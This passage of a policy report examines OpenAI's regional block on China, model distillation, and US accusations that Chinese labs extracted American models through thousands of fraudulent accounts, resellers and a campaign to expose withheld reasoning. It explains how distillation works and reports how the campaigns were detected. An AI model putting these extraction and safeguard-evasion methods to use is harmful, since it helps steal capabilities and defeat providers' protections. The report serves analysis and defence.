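When a customer uses the API, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on OpenAI's servers. To steal them, someone would have to break into OpenAI's systems or get help from an employee, and blocking API requests from China prevents neither. As a partial exception, Carlini recovered one layer from each of two small models through the API, but this fell far short of a working copy.

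A regional block has a better chance of protecting the models' abilities, which a competitor can partly copy from their answers. It might also keep the models away from people who would use them for hacking or propaganda.

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model into a second one, a developer sends the stronger model a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and saves its answers. The developer discards the bad answers, which for code can be found by running each program, and trains the second model on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. Training adjusts the second model's weights so that, token by token, it becomes more likely to produce the stronger model's answers. If the examples are varied enough, it also gets better at similar problems outside the set.

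The stronger model can also grade the second model's own answers. The developer then uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the second model to give more answers of the kinds that were graded highly.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning makes good training material because it contains the intermediate steps. OpenAI withholds it from customers, and the company's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

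Distillation produces only a partial copy, because the second model learns only from answers to the prompts the developer sends. Companies also commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but objects to competitors using it to acquire abilities that would take far more time and money to develop independently.

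OpenAI's customers own the answers they receive, but the company's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract, forbid using them to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". Customers may use the answers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to build tools that sort and classify data if they keep those tools in-house.

The contract term is hard to enforce against someone who signed up under a false name or bought access from a reseller. Even when OpenAI can identify the customer, the contract requires private arbitration for most disputes, although OpenAI can ask a court to stop unauthorised use. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

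### Accusations since the block

Just Security, a US law and policy journal, reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024, a few months after the block took effect. OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had used its models' answers to train R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood noted that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve R1. But developers routinely train on outside data, so this does not establish that the data came from OpenAI.

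In February 2026, OpenAI told the House that DeepSeek had kept trying to distil leading American models. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and said it had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

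Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so Anthropic would have struggled to find the accounts by volume alone. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which had seen the letter.

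OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba the same month because it suspected distillation, and it informed the US government. The Financial Times reported this in July. Free Press Journal's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026), gives no figures for the suspected distillation and no reply from Alibaba.

Moonshot became the main target after it released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

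On 30 September OpenAI accused people working on Moonshot's behalf of a campaign to make its models reveal the reasoning they normally withhold. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. It had identified 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July.

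OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That is plausible, since details could help other groups avoid detection, but it means outsiders cannot check the attribution. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply. The busiest days came more than a week after K3's release, so those prompts could not have helped train the version Moonshot had just released.

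In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Caixin Global reported that the agencies linked Kimi K3 to data from Claude Fable 5, and an earlier Moonshot model to data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

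The fullest Chinese reply came from the Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July. The ministry said the charges had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models came out too soon after their American rivals for distillation to explain their quality, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

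The argument about timing is weak if a developer can redirect its collection quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That account also comes from an accuser. A company can do a great deal of its own research and still copy some abilities from a rival.

If even part of the American account is right, Chinese firms distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a large scale while both companies refused to serve China.

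### What US law controls

No US rule required OpenAI to cut off China in July 2024. The United States had broad sanctions on some of the other places missing from OpenAI's supported list, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba. OpenAI's Business Terms bar use in any country under a US embargo, but China was not under one.

The main American controls on Chinese AI cover hardware. Companies have needed licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, when the first sweeping controls began, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese companies could still rent these chips in data centres abroad, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale rentals.

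In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule extending export controls to model weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. Weights that a developer had already published were exempt. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

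Even that rule would not have required a block like OpenAI's, because an API customer never receives the weights. Selling ordinary API access remained lawful unless another control applied to the buyer or the location.

In June 2026 the US government began to limit access to particular models. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models. AsiaOne reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries might deploy them. Anthropic disputed the order but disabled the models worldwide.

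Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whose names it had first shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described this as a voluntary, short-term step and hoped to release the model generally within weeks. Both limits proved temporary, and by December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were selling newer models to the public.

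An approved list of customers is harder to get around than a regional block, because a new account has no access until someone clears it. The list also shuts out nearly everyone at first. Critics objected that there were no published criteria and no right of appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported. The draft would cover Chinese companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but it exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. A developer in Chicago could therefore still use a Chinese model through its maker's API. At the time of the proposal, neither government treated ordinary API access as an export that needed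 a licence.

### Serving Chinese companies in Singapore

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of links to China's military. The Pentagon had added Alibaba in June, and Alibaba was challenging the decision.

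The sales were legal. The 1260H list does not bar American companies from selling AI services to the businesses on it. The export controls in force covered specific entities and locations, and Singapore was not a restricted location.

The sales also complied with OpenAI's location rule, which bars customers based on where they use the service. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the investigation, gives the fullest account of the company's explanation. OpenAI said it served Chinese-owned organisations in places where it could monitor compliance and detect distillation, and that a company's origin was not the only factor in its decisions. Google offered its services in Hong Kong as well as Singapore, under terms that forbid distillation, but conceded that geographic limits were easy to evade.

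Anthropic adds an ownership rule. Its policy, as clarified from 12 November 2026, bars organisations with their headquarters or legal registration in an unsupported region, and organisations that people or companies there control or own by a majority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) sets out the wording. The two companies' rules lead to different answers for some customers:

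| Customer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up in Shenzhen | No | No |
| A German manufacturer's office in Shanghai | No | No |
| The Singapore unit of a Chinese company | Yes, if OpenAI can monitor its use | No |
| A London start-up with a majority owner in Beijing | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A Chinese citizen working for a Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes | Yes |

If the aim is to keep a model's abilities from a rival company, a rule based on ownership makes more sense than one based on location, because Alibaba's engineers in Singapore can easily send the model's answers to Hangzhou. But Anthropic then has to find out who owns each customer. IP addresses don't show ownership, and company records may conceal the real owner. Anthropic acknowledged that the ban was hard to enforce, and it had begun to close some loopholes only a week before the Financial Times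 published its findings.

Alibaba's case allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. OpenAI let the company's Singapore unit buy access and later suspended Alibaba-linked users. Anthropic banned Alibaba altogether and then reported almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Neither policy prevented suspected distillation. OpenAI may have found it easier to identify customers who had no reason to hide their employer, but public reports do not explain how it traced the users it suspended.

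### The case for blocking, and the objections

Supporters of tighter limits connect distillation to the chip controls. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that those controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which Chinese developers are trying to overcome. Training on an American model's answers is one way to do so, because the model's maker has already done much of the computing needed to produce a capable model. If OpenAI sold those answers to Chinese developers without restriction, it would undo part of what the chip controls achieve.

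On this view, a block is useful if it makes copying slower or more expensive, even if some distillers evade it. A distiller who has to create thousands of false accounts or maintain several routes to a model spends time and money that an ordinary customer does not.

Resellers' discounts weaken this argument, because a Chinese buyer may pay less than a customer in Singapore. But the buyer risks getting a different model from the one advertised, a practice Zhang and colleagues found signs of. A distiller who pays for GPT-5 and receives a small model's answers would be training on poor data.

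Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. A company that collects millions of answers for distillation can lose many accounts and still keep what it has gathered, while an ordinary developer with one account loses access when the provider closes it.

Some evidence suggests that obstacles slow Chinese companies down. On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In it, one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai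 did not immediately comment.

This account comes from a single anonymous source, who credits the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have built against distillation. The source does not mention regional blocks, which were in place throughout Z.ai's earlier progress. OpenAI's safeguards after the July campaign included tighter sign-up controls, expanded network monitoring and a fix for the flaw that had exposed its models' reasoning. Such measures can work against a customer in any country. Overseas computing power is a separate matter from API access, but Moonshot expected that losing all of it would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

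The case that a block protects the public is weaker. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons criticising American technology policy and tariffs. Their owners reached ChatGPT through VPNs. OpenAI banned the accounts after investigating their activity, as it had with the influence campaigns of 2024.

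People behind such campaigns can also use other models. CyberScoop describes an operation against critics of the Chinese government that involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and models from Chinese developers. OpenAI found only one ChatGPT account belonging to it. Losing that account would barely have hindered the operation, while OpenAI learned about the campaign from what the account's user typed.

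The alternatives for hacking are also improving. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in cyber abilities (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A block could still deny attackers an American model, but this helps only while that model is well ahead of anything else they can get.

Opponents of blocking also argue that a provider learns more from users it serves openly than from those it drives to a relay, where many people share one account. This argument is weaker for a company that intends to distil the provider's model, since it would have reason to hide its activity even if it could buy access in its own name.

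The harm to ordinary developers is easier to establish. Those in China had to rebuild their products or rely on workarounds, and some customers elsewhere received puzzling warnings. Defenders of the block can point out that Chinese developers now have good domestic models, which reduces the harm to them. But others in China can use those models too, so a block withholds less from them.

Some American companies want narrower remedies. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Caixin Global reports that they urged lawmakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures and to leave legitimate distillation alone. Several of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models, and in August Meta released a model trained partly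 through distillation.
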